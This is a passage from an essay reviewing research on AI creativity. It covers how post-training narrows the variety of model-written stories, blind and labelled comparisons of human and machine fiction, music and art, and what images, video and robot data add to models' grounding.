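Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story was. They treated its answers as a point in a space with many dimensions and took the average distance to its 25 nearest neighbours. They then ranked the stories by this distance, from 0 for the most ordinary to 1 for the rarest. Human stories averaged 0.71 and models' stories 0.49. In a random pairing of a human story with a model's, the human story would be rarer about 73% of the time. The rarest 1% of stories included 42 by humans and 41 by models, though models had written five times as many stories overall.

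Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison, in which most of the possible neighbours were stories by models. Even if people and models wrote equally varied stories but favoured different kinds, a human story would have fewer close neighbours, and so count as rarer, because the collection held fewer human stories. But the human stories were also more spread out when measured only against other human stories. Their average distance from their own centre was about a fifth greater than the equivalent distance for a typical model.

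A magazine that replaced all its contributors with one model would therefore get less varied stories. But comparing one model with many authors doesn't show that the model has a narrower range than a single author.

### Below pulp fiction

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, think models' stories lack a stance. They had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on how they deal with culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Fifty were by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Woolf, 30 came from pulp magazines, and 20 were by models.

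| | Canonical | Pulp | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Emotion | 4.15 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| Philosophy | 3.95 | 3.68 | 2.59 |
| Average | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.83 |

The models came closest to the canonical authors on emotion, where the gap was 0.79, compared with 1.41 for culture and 1.36 for philosophy. Wang and Zhou suggest that models can learn emotional patterns from text, but that cultural and philosophical depth require an author to take a position. They argue that pulp writers also followed formulas but still wrote from particular places in society. Their argument resembles De Jaegher's claim that nothing matters to a machine, but it also predicts where the models' stories should be weakest.

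The evidence is thin. The 20 stories by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama came from a 2024 dataset, and Wang and Zhou deliberately included five of low quality. They report no ratings by professional critics. The scores for canonical and pulp stories also did not differ significantly, so the method may miss much of what critics value in Chekhov.

Wang and Zhou also had GPT-5-mini score each work from its title and author alone. For all three groups, including the models' stories, the average scores stayed within 0.09 points of those it gave after reading the text. Nobody has written criticism of an unknown story by Mistral, so a judge that sees only the title and author has almost no information about the story itself. If the judge gives such stories about the same low average whether or not it reads them, the scores may depend little on the text. Wang and Zhou, however, take the close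 match as a sign of robustness.

### One model before and after post-training

If post-training causes the differences, they should grow as a model goes through it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narrative Flattening* with OLMo, an open language model whose developers have released versions from each stage. They cut off 3,353 human stories partway through and had four versions of the same model continue them. The first was the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The others came after instruction tuning, after training on preferences, and after training on problems with checkable answers.

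The researchers measured how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic. They calculated how much the meaning changes from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of those changes by their mean. A story that stays on one subject and then jumps to another scores high, and one whose meaning changes by the same amount with every sentence scores 0. They also classified the emotion in each sentence and compared the style of whole stories. The table gives the results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

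| | People | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style between stories (people = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Post-training made the stories calmer, more even and more alike. The lack of a body can't explain this change. The base model also wrote unlike people, with far too much conflict and styles that varied wildly from story to story.

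In Li and colleagues' figures, the final model was closer to people than the base model on conflict, surprise and curiosity, and about equally far off on neutral sentences. The base model had 27 points more conflict than human writing, and the final model had 12.5 points less. These figures don't support the paper's statement that the final model was further from people on emotion. Post-training did take the model further from people in the rhythm of its topics and in its overall style. It therefore replaced one set of departures from human writing with another, less varied set.

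Li and colleagues had each version of the model continue the same opening five times, and the final model's continuations varied less than half as much as the base model's. This is stronger evidence of lost variety than a comparison between one model and many authors, because it compares versions of the same model. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a story from *The New Yorker* or one from a free website for amateurs.

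Li and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison with the base model. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it, so some of the first change could come from that instruction. The format stayed the same between instruction tuning and preference training, yet the variety of style still fell from 0.84 to 0.49 of the human level.

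*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that preference training has tended to reduce the variety of a model's output, while fine-tuning on examples can leave it either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1, which had undergone neither kind of training, came closest overall to the stylistic range of human English.

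### A taste for the typical

One reason why preference training reduces variety may be that raters tend to favour answers that a base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are just as correct. A standard form of preference training rewards what raters like but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

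where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a model sets 50% of its stories in a village, 30% in a bakery and 20% in a lighthouse. If α/β is 2, training cubes these shares to 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 78%, 17% and 5%. The bakery loses almost half its share even though the raters never objected to bakeries.

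Stories written by language models often repeat the same details. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories included a lighthouse, about a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. "Baker", also among the eleven, appeared at eight times its rate in published novels. The models came from four different organisations, so the repetition is not limited to one model.

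A preference for typical text doesn't easily explain why models use the name Elias so often, because it occurs only about 3 times per million words in recent novels, compared with 2,428 times per million in the models' stories. In the fiction within OLMo 3's post-training data, it occurs 53 times per million. Stories with any of the eleven words made up 3% of the stories used for instruction tuning, 8% of those for preference training and 11% of those for the last stage. The later stages are therefore the most likely source, but the training must have amplified these stories far beyond their share of the data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but have not tested, that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill much of the other fiction in the data, which would leave stories like those about lighthouse keepers.

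### Prompts and sampling

A user who wants fewer lighthouses can ask for something else or raise the temperature. In the example of the village and the bakery, applying a temperature of 3 to the choice of setting would restore the original proportions exactly. But a real program applies the temperature to every token, so a temperature high enough to restore the bakery's share would also make the text ungrammatical. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that changing the sampling settings made stories less alike in models without preference training, but had little effect in models with it. None of the common remedies tested in the paper made a meaningful difference.

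Better prompts make models' fiction somewhat more like people's. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. A longer prompt that asked for more detail brought the models closer to people on some measures of coherence but not on others. The human stories also remained much less predictable. When one of the models predicted each next token, it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11.5 equally likely tokens in the human stories, compared with 2.7 to 4.1 in the models' stories. Models may predict each other's prose well because they learned from similar data, so predictability isn't a pure measure of originality.

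Rohrbacher and colleagues tried three other wordings of their prompt on the open models, and the main patterns held. However, every version told the model that it was an award-winning author. That could well have led it to write more atmospheric description, and the check can't rule this out. Atmosphere also rose at the start of each chapter, as one might expect when a model receives a new request. This rise alone doesn't explain the difference from human fiction, because the English total was at least twice the human level even at its lowest point within a chapter.

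### A design that would separate the causes

Li and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training but did not count bodily sensations. Russell and colleagues counted them, but only in stories by post-trained models. So nobody yet knows whether a base model also fills its stories with bodily sensations such as a tight chest.

An experiment could give the base version and each later version of one model the same openings of recent stories, in the same format and without instructions. It would repeat this at several temperatures, and also try the later versions with different prompts, including at least one that doesn't mention awards. If the tight chests appeared only in the later versions, post-training would be the cause. The request would be the cause if they appeared with some prompts but not others. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books, which can make its prose much harder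 to detect as machine-written, is a related test because it changes the model's training without giving it a body.

Any difference from human fiction that remained in the base model under all these conditions could come from its lack of a body, its size, or gaps in its training data. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train two copies on the same text, give one some experience of handling objects, and see whether its stories changed. Counting sensory words would not be enough, because models already use plenty. Bakers would have to read baking scenes without knowing which copy wrote them and mark every place where the dough behaves unrealistically.

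## Blind comparisons of human and machine work

Researchers have asked trained writers, ordinary readers and music lovers to judge human and machine work without knowing which was which. The results depend on who is judging, how the model was trained and how much of the work the judges see. Nobody appears to have asked a panel of bakers to judge machine-written baking scenes.

### Fifty authors, 450 words at a time

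In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people and models to write passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The human writers had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in creative writing. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Both groups worked from the same instructions, which described the content in detail.

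Readers saw one human passage and one machine passage in random order, and chose which was closer to the author's style or which was better written. The 28 trained readers came from the same group of MFA writers, and none of them judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers were recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the 50 authors.

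### Reading the odds ratios

The study's results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the machine's passage in 74 pairs out of 100, the odds of choosing it are 74/26, or about 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 26/74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 8.1. A ratio of 1 would mean readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 would mean they preferred the human passages.

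Since a choice for one passage is always a choice against the other, the ratio is the square of the machine's odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of pairs that the machine wins. Solving for p turns any of the study's ratios back into a percentage. For the fine-tuned model, the results match the percentages that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. The percentages below are approximate for the models that received only a prompt.

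| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 (26%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the models had only a prompt, trained readers thought the human passage was better written in about 74% of pairs, or roughly three to one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe results like this as six- to eightfold preferences, which sounds like a larger margin.

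After fine-tuning, trained readers clearly found the machine's writing closer to the author's style. Whether they preferred its quality is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, so the machine's true share of wins could be from about 52% to 63%.

The trained readers agreed with each other too often to have been nearly guessing, despite the 58% share. The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the fine-tuned passages, kappa was 0.67 among trained readers. If chance alone would make two readers agree half the time, they agreed in about 83% of cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67). The machine must have clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others. Kappa among general readers was only 0.12, or agreement in about 56% of cases by the same calculation, so their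 preference for the machine was strong on average but was weak evidence about any particular passage.

### What fine-tuning changed

Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Trained readers liked a prompted passage less when Pangram rated it more likely to be machine-written. General readers' preferences were much less closely related to that rating.

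Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of machine-like habits of style, especially clichés, but their analysis only partly supports this. The stylistic features they measured accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and trained readers' dislike before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. More than four fifths of the original link must come from something else, such as the choice of details or the order in which a passage reveals them.

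The amount of an author's text used in fine-tuning made almost no difference to how well the model did. If fine-tuning had taught the model to write well from scratch, many novels would probably have helped more than a few. It seems more likely that GPT-4o could already write in many ways and that fine-tuning directed it to one of them. Retraining GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory ratings had a similar result, since a limited amount of training brought out information the model probably already had.

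This result counts against the view that machine prose is poor because its author has no body. Trained readers strongly disliked what the models wrote from a prompt, but training on more text, at a median cost of $81 per author including generation, reversed their verdict. A model without a body could therefore learn to avoid whatever they had disliked. Someone could reply that the model borrowed the experience of Han Kang or Rushdie from their books, but people who think records of experience are enough already hold that view.

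### What a short imitation leaves out

The human writers were also imitating another author's style, which is not how they normally write. An MFA writer who imitates Marilynne Robinson poorly may still write very well in their own style. The study compared only imitations, so it doesn't show how the model's passages would fare against new ones by Robinson.

The task also removed many of the decisions a writer normally makes. The instructions supplied the content, the author had already created the style, and the passages were too short for plot problems to develop. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent, though they expected later models to do so. They argue that a passage is still a meaningful test because a writer must sustain voice and quality throughout a longer work. They are right that a good book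 needs good passages, but it also needs consistency between them, such as a narrator who remembers in chapter nine what happened in chapter two.

Style was also the fine-tuned model's strongest area by a large margin, as one would expect after extra training on the author's complete works. In Boden's terms, the model was exploring a style whose rules someone else had made. This is creative work, and many human writers do little else, but the comparison could not measure the ability to create a new style.

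### Readers of whole stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories on 1,682 general readers, as reported in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Each participant read one of six stories. People wrote three of them, and ChatGPT wrote the other three, each on a theme similar to that of a human story. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories as more absorbing and of higher quality.

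Absorption matters more than quality to many readers of fiction, and one might have expected a machine to fail at it first. Weisberg suggests that the machine's stories were easier to read because they were clearer and usually stated their themes outright. Russell and colleagues likewise found that narrators comment on the theme more often in models' stories than in people's.

The result is less certain than it might seem with 1,682 readers. That many people let the researchers measure the differences between these six stories quite precisely, but only three were by people and three by ChatGPT. Even a ChatGPT win in all three matched pairs would have been weak evidence, because it would happen one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½) if neither people nor ChatGPT wrote better stories in general. A firmer comparison would need more stories rather than more readers of the same ones.

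In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), twenty people read two stories by GPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, a major Italian novelist of the twentieth century, without knowing who had written them. They slightly preferred GPT-4o's stories. Readers evidently don't always prefer a famous author's work when they don't know who wrote it. But the study doesn't show that GPT-4o writes better than Moravia, since one story is a poor sample of his work and 20 people are a small sample of Italian readers.

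The press drew a different conclusion from the Villanova experiment. The dpa headline, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), is about recognition. The ratings don't measure that, because a reader can find a story absorbing and still know that a machine wrote it.

### Machines that recognise machines

Current models are much better at telling human from machine writing than the models that wrote the stories in these experiments. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, without letting them search the web. GPT-4o, from 2024, told human prose from machine prose about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. In a larger set of texts, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the entirely machine-written texts and misclassified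 one human text out of 9,687.

The models did nearly as well on stories that appeared after their training data ended, so they can't have relied mainly on remembering the answers. For some of the stories, people had retold a model's plot in their own words. Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a machine's in 98% of these cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Some machine-made plots are evidently recognisable even after a person has rewritten every sentence, as the work on narrative choices in models' stories would suggest.

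General readers may therefore prefer machine writing, or fail to notice it, because they don't notice or don't mind how it differs from human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers noticed differences that their general readers mostly missed, and a current model might detect differences that both groups missed. The fine-tuned passages would be a good test of this, because they got past the detectors available at the time.

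Human writers can be recognisable too. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by human writers it said it knew well. Critics praise novelists for having an unmistakable voice, so it would be odd to fault a machine merely for having one. The objection is stronger when a model uses the same voice for everyone who asks it for a story.

Desai and colleagues begin with a dispute that shows people can agree about how good a story is and still disagree about who wrote it. In May 2026, people accused a writer in contention for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether it was machine-made, and many people mocked the magazine for this. An investigation cleared the author, and the story won the overall prize.

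### Bach, BachBot and a baroque quiz

An older test used the music of Johann Sebastian Bach, who left several hundred chorales, short four-part hymns that follow fairly strict rules. *Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM* presents BachBot, a neural network of an older and simpler design than today's language models. On a website, 2,336 people tried to tell its music from Bach's, and they were right only 1% more often than if they had guessed.

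BachBot learned something about harmony without any instruction in music theory. Parts of its network came to respond to chords, to cadences (the endings of phrases) and to the tonic, the home note or chord of a key. This is good evidence that a system can learn, from notes alone, some of the structure that musicians learn. But BachBot was a modest network, and it fooled many people years ago. Fooling general listeners with short chorales is therefore an easy test, and we learn little more when a much more powerful system passes it.

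More recent figures can be hard to interpret. Sayers (2026), in *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*, reports a survey in which only 3% of listeners could tell AI music from human music. This could mean that 3% judged every track correctly. With five tracks, 1 in 32 people, or about 3%, would do so by tossing a coin. It can't mean that listeners judged single tracks correctly 3% of the time, since coin tosses would get about half of them right. Interpreting the figure requires knowing the number of tracks and the possible answers.

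The baroque listening test that Koenfucius took in October 2026 has a better design. The music theorist and composer who posts as aug5thmusic put together sixteen one-minute pieces, some by human composers and the rest by recent AI systems. Participants had to guess the origin of each piece, say how confident they were, rate it, and say whether they recognised it, since anyone who did would already know its origin.

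A test of sixteen pieces can provide some evidence about an individual listener, since someone who guesses will get eight right on average and twelve or more right only about 4% of the time. But the total score can hide a tendency to favour one answer. Koenfucius recognised none of the pieces, was unimpressed by many, and labelled most of them as AI with little confidence. A listener who says "AI" every time will get every machine-made piece right and every human-made piece wrong. The analysis therefore has to count how often listeners mistake human work for AI as well as how often they mistake AI work for human. It should also report professional musicians separately from people who merely like the music.

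Performers might be the best judges of whether a machine's music reflects an understanding of the body. People listening to a software-made recording may not notice that a phrase leaves a singer no time to breathe, or that a chord is too wide for any hand. A choir or an organist given the scores would probably notice in the first rehearsal. But a program could learn to avoid these problems from scores that people have sung and played, so a performable score would not prove that it understood why they mattered.

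### A brushstroke nobody made

Many people think they can feel the painter's hand in a painting. In *Misembodied Experiences of Artificial Art*, McClelland argues that machine-made art can also produce this feeling. According to a well-known theory, people understand an action partly by simulating it with the brain systems they would use to perform it. Someone looking at one of Jackson Pollock's splashed canvases may simulate throwing the paint, sense anger in the movement, and experience the painting as angry.

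McClelland describes two experiments in support. Kirsch, Dawson and Cross found that people enjoyed watching a ballet move more after being taught to do it. Leder, Bär and Topolinski had people look at pointillist paintings, which are made of small dots of colour, while dabbing with a pencil, making brushing movements or keeping their hands still. Those who dabbed, as the painters had done, liked the paintings most, and those who brushed liked them least. These results suggest that movement affects enjoyment, although the ballet students might also have enjoyed recognising something they had just learned.

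McClelland argues that people can't reliably identify a machine's pictures by the absence of felt gesture, even though an image generator makes no strokes. In informal classroom tests, students took many AI-generated images for human ones. The generator learned from pictures of paintings that people had made with brushes, so its pictures contain marks that look like brushstrokes. The viewer's body responds to these marks, and would do so even if the viewer knew where they came from. McClelland calls this misembodiment, meaning that viewers respond to the picture as if an embodied artist had made it.

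The classroom tests are weaker support than they seem, because students who judge pictures by subject, colour or the number of fingers could mistake a machine's picture for a person's without simulating any gesture. Repeating the pencil experiment with machine-made pointillist pictures would test McClelland's claim more directly. If dabbing increased people's liking for these pictures as much as for the real paintings, McClelland would be right about that style. If it increased their liking only for the real paintings, viewers would be detecting something through their own movements that they miss when they guess explicitly.

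In either case, feeling a gesture in a work doesn't prove that anyone made it. This is also true of human art, since a forger with a fine brush could spend an afternoon building up a stroke that looks as if it took half a second. McClelland also argues that the value of a human painting has little to do with whether the viewer's bodily response to it is accurate, and that machine-made pictures should be judged by the same standard.

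Koenfucius calls something similar "emotional pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in electrical sockets, and thinks the effect ends when people learn that there is no person behind the work. McClelland expects the bodily response to continue even after people know this. Both could be right, since a viewer might still feel the sweep of a stroke but no longer care about it.

### The same words under another name

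Experimenters can measure how knowing a work's origin affects people's judgment of it by changing the label and keeping the work the same. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports on 16 such experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, 27,491 people took part. In the first five experiments, participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and those told that a machine had written the text rated it lower than those told that a person had. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this penalty, but it persisted.

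They also varied the writing between first and third person, and between human characters and aliens, animals or robots. If readers marked down the machine because it hadn't lived what it described, they would presumably mind less when the story was about a robot. The penalty appeared throughout, so it looks more like a general distrust of machine authors than a judgement about which experiences an author needs. According to the University of Michigan, people tend to see such work as inauthentic.

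Sears and Weisberg varied both the text and the label, and readers gave higher ratings to ChatGPT's stories and to stories they believed a person had written. Il Foglio reports that readers especially liked ChatGPT's stories when they thought a person had written them. The full headline of Talker News' *Did a robot write that?* (2026) says that people "prefer AI authors", which matches the readers' preference for ChatGPT's stories but not their preference for stories they believed were human work.

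Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers in a blind test rate a machine's story 0.3 points higher than a person's, and that believing a story has a human author adds 0.5 points to its rating. If the stories are correctly labelled, the human story wins by 0.2, though the texts are the same. Blind tests are the right way to compare texts, but readers normally know who wrote a book, or think they do, so the labelled comparison is a better guide to what they will choose in a bookshop.

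An Italian survey found the same division in people's attitudes to sound and pictures. For *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions* (2026), Micalizzi showed human and AI works to a representative sample of the population. People often found the AI works technically skilled and aesthetically convincing, but rarely accepted them as fully creative or as the work of an author. Micalizzi links this reluctance to the belief that creativity requires intention, emotion and a life in a particular setting. These are facts about a maker that nobody can hear or see directly in a finished piece. The survey therefore shows what people mean by "creative" more than any defect in the works, and someone who shares Kelly's view of artists would say that people are right to use the word that way.

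Koenfucius doubts that anyone would think less of a building, a wallpaper pattern or a car on learning that a machine had designed it. If so, the penalty for a machine label should shrink for work that people don't treat as one person addressing another. A cheap experiment could test this by showing people wallpaper and love poems, each with a human and a machine label.

### From a passage to a career

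Winning a blind comparison shows that a particular set of judges liked a particular set of products at least as much as the alternatives. A fine-tuned model from 2024 met that standard with trained readers when it wrote short literary passages in the style of a known author, with the content supplied. This is a considerable achievement, and it shows that writing such passages does not require a body.

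The model might still be unable to write the rest of the book. If its passages were as good as any person's, but each had a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, a 100,000-word novel made up of about 222 passages of 450 words would have a 0.99²²², or about 11%, chance of containing no contradictions. Readers who see one passage at a time can't notice when it contradicts another. Human novelists make such mistakes too, and catch many of them by rereading, which current models can also do. But a test of competence would have to include rereading, an editor's objections, and the writer's response to them.

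Developing as a writer over a career takes more than producing another good story in the same style. James Joyce published *Dubliners* in 1914 and *Ulysses* in 1922. A model fine-tuned on *Dubliners* might win every comparison for writing another story like those in it, but its training wouldn't lead it to write *Ulysses*. Researchers could train a model only on an author's early books and ask it for the next one, but matching the author's own next book would be the wrong standard, because nobody else would have written *Ulysses* either. Judges would have to decide whether the new book developed the earlier work or merely differed from it. Most human writers would fail this test, so it would be unreasonable to require a model to pass it as proof of ordinary competence.

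Preferences are even less informative about understanding. The MFA writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had bodies and decades of experience of the things people write about, yet a fine-tuned GPT-4o beat them on quality in 58% of pairs. That result doesn't show that GPT-4o understands grief, hunger or wet dough better than the writers do.

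## What changes when models learn from images, video and robot bodies

GPT-4o's training included text about wet dough and pictures of it, but GPT-4o has never handled any. Developers can supplement text in several ways, and a learner gets something different from each:

- Recorded perception includes photographs, sound and film. A film of kneading shows how dough moves under someone's hands.
- Recorded action adds what the person or robot did, such as how far each joint turned and how hard the hand pushed.
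- Feedback comes from the learner's own actions. It pushes the dough and observes what happens.

### What copying a baker can't reveal

A model can check some of its expectations against recordings. For instance, it can predict the next second of a film and compare the prediction with what follows. But a recording of a baker can't show what would have happened if the baker had done something else, and the model's guesses about that can be badly wrong.

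In a made-up example, 50 of 100 doughs are too wet. The baker can feel this, but no camera shows it. The baker works extra flour into 45 of the wet doughs and 5 of the good ones. A wet dough spreads across the tray 80% of the time without extra flour and 40% of the time with it. A good dough spreads 20% of the time either way.

| | Doughs | Loaves that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flour | 45 wet, 5 good | 18 + 1 = 19 of 50 (38%) |
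| No extra flour | 5 wet, 45 good | 4 + 9 = 13 of 50 (26%) |

A learner with only these records would conclude that extra flour makes loaves spread. If it added extra flour to half of the doughs at random, 30% of those loaves would spread, compared with 50% of the others. It would then learn that extra flour reduces spreading, without ever having felt the dough.

A note of which doughs were wet would also correct the mistake, so feedback matters most where makers act on something they don't record, as skilled people often do. For feedback to help, the learner has to choose its own actions, because if the baker told it when to add flour, its own loaves would give the same misleading figures. Correcting this mistake is a separate benefit from the one in imitation learning, where an expert's corrections stop small errors from piling up.

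### Which way the nail points

Pictures might still supply a lot that sentences leave out. Someone who reads that a man hammered a nail into a wall will expect the nail to be horizontal, though the sentence doesn't specify its direction. In a standard experiment, people read such a sentence, see a picture of a nail, and say whether the sentence mentioned that object. They answer faster when the pictured nail points the way the sentence implies.

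*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) adapted these experiments for models. Its main model, ImageBind, had learned to connect images with text, sound, and readings of depth, heat and motion. ImageBind turns sentences, pictures and sounds into vectors in the same space, so the researchers could measure how close they were by cosine similarity. They tested whether a sentence was closer to the picture or sound that fitted it than to one that didn't, then repeated the test with plain descriptions, such as "the nail is horizontal".

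| Feature | Example | Fit with the implying sentence | Fit with the plain description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | an eagle in its nest or in the sky | yes | yes |
| Colour | coffee with or without milk | yes | yes |
| Orientation | a nail in a wall or a floor | no | yes |
| Apparent size | a bottle in the fridge or far along a counter | no | no |
| Loudness | a baby crying close by or down the hall | no | no |

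ImageBind could tell a horizontal nail from a vertical one, but did not connect hammering a nail into a wall with the nail being horizontal. It failed both tests on size and loudness, which depend on where the observer is. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may learn to ignore such features. Someone captioning a photo "beer bottle" rarely needs to mention how far away the photographer stood, but someone with a body always sees a bottle from a particular place and has to know how far to reach for it.

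GPT-2, a text-only model of similar size, showed no sensitivity to any of the implied features. This fits the idea that images helped ImageBind, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and they were also trained on different tasks. The effect of images is therefore as hard to isolate here as in Xu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with its text-only predecessor.

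The researchers also tested whether the models' scores could account for how fast people answered. People took about 47 milliseconds longer when the picture didn't fit. ImageBind's scores predicted answering times, with an increase of 1 in the cosine corresponding to an answer 823 milliseconds faster. But many of the differences between fitting and unfitting pictures were only about 0.01, which predicts a difference of about 8 milliseconds and leaves most of the human effect unexplained.

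More training data may not bring models closer to people's responses to shape. The model ViLT, which processes words and images together in one network, predicted those responses better than CLIP, which processes them separately, although ViLT had learned from far less data.

All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably answer correctly if asked which way the nail pointed. But the experiment measured whether models pick up such implied details from a sentence without being asked. Models were also weak at this when they listed properties of abstract nouns.

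### A person made of dots

A point-light display shows a person as about a dozen dots, one for each main joint, and people readily recognise the figure as human. Kadambi and colleagues gave several models a single frame from one of these displays, with the limbs stretched out to make the figure clearer. One version of Gemini 2.0 described it as a constellation, while others recognised a body. When the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed.

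According to UCLA Health, people pass this test because they have spent a lifetime moving their own bodies. But the same article says that even newborns, who have hardly any such experience, recognise the figures. If they can, the ability must come largely from how evolution has shaped the brain rather than from moving around. That still gives people an advantage over models, much like the one Collins came to think Madeleine had.

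The improvement between versions of Gemini also counts against this explanation, since no version had a body. A single picture is too little to measure what models can do, and a still frame leaves out the movement that makes these displays so striking. The ActPLD benchmark, presented in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025), tests whether models can identify actions from the dots. Kadambi and colleagues report that models still performed far worse than people on moving displays in 2025.

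A model can overcome some failures of this kind without getting a body. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* describes training a model called LLaVA to work out how a scene looks to a person in the picture. LLaVA had lacked a useful description of that person's body, so the researchers gave it extra tokens for the positions of the person's shoulders and hips, and trained it to predict from these which way the person faced. LLaVA then answered every question correctly when the person faced a different way from the viewer, and scored 95% overall.

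### What a film shows about weight

Unlike still images, video shows how things move, so it contains a good deal of information about physics. A dropped ball falls about 4.9 metres in the first second and 14.7 in the next, if nothing slows it. A model trained to predict the next frame could learn this pattern from enough footage of falling objects, without anyone stating the rule.

Footage of a falling ball reveals little about its weight, though. A lead ball and a wooden one, painted to look the same, fall almost identically over a short distance. A film of someone lifting them would show the difference, because the person would strain to lift the lead one. Films of people handling things therefore contain evidence about weight, as people's writing does. Such evidence might have helped the novelist whose thief put a cube of uranium in a coat pocket. A child can compare the balls by picking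 them up, but a model learning from film depends on somebody having filmed the right lift.

Realistic footage is not good evidence that a video model has learned the physics, because it may have learned only what such scenes usually look like. A better test uses events that break the usual pattern. When a car speeds up, for example, loose objects slide towards the back, but a helium balloon drifts forward. Even this would be a poor test for a model trained on clips of balloons in cars, so an experimenter would have to film something new.

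A child's own actions shape what is in a recording made from the child's point of view. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* describes a network, by Vong and colleagues, that learned from audio and video recorded around one infant. It learned words well enough to recognise a ball it had never seen as a ball. This counts against the claim that word learning needs a learner who acts. But when an infant turns towards a ball or drops it to see what happens, the recording includes the result of an experiment that the infant, rather than the network, came up with.

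The paper argues that although multimodal models connect words with images, they still lack "organic" grounding. This objection is close to Harnad's, and learning words better would not resolve it.

### Language models at the controls

Robots can give a model recorded actions, feedback, or both. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first Gemini Robotics as Gemini 2.0 with physical movement added as a new kind of output. Such systems, called vision-language-action models, take in images and instructions and produce movements. Developers usually train them on specially collected data (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). These models therefore start with what a general model has learned from human-made text and images, and learn to act from further examples.

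*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model of this type in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous system's, depending on the task. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the line needed, with 96% success. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

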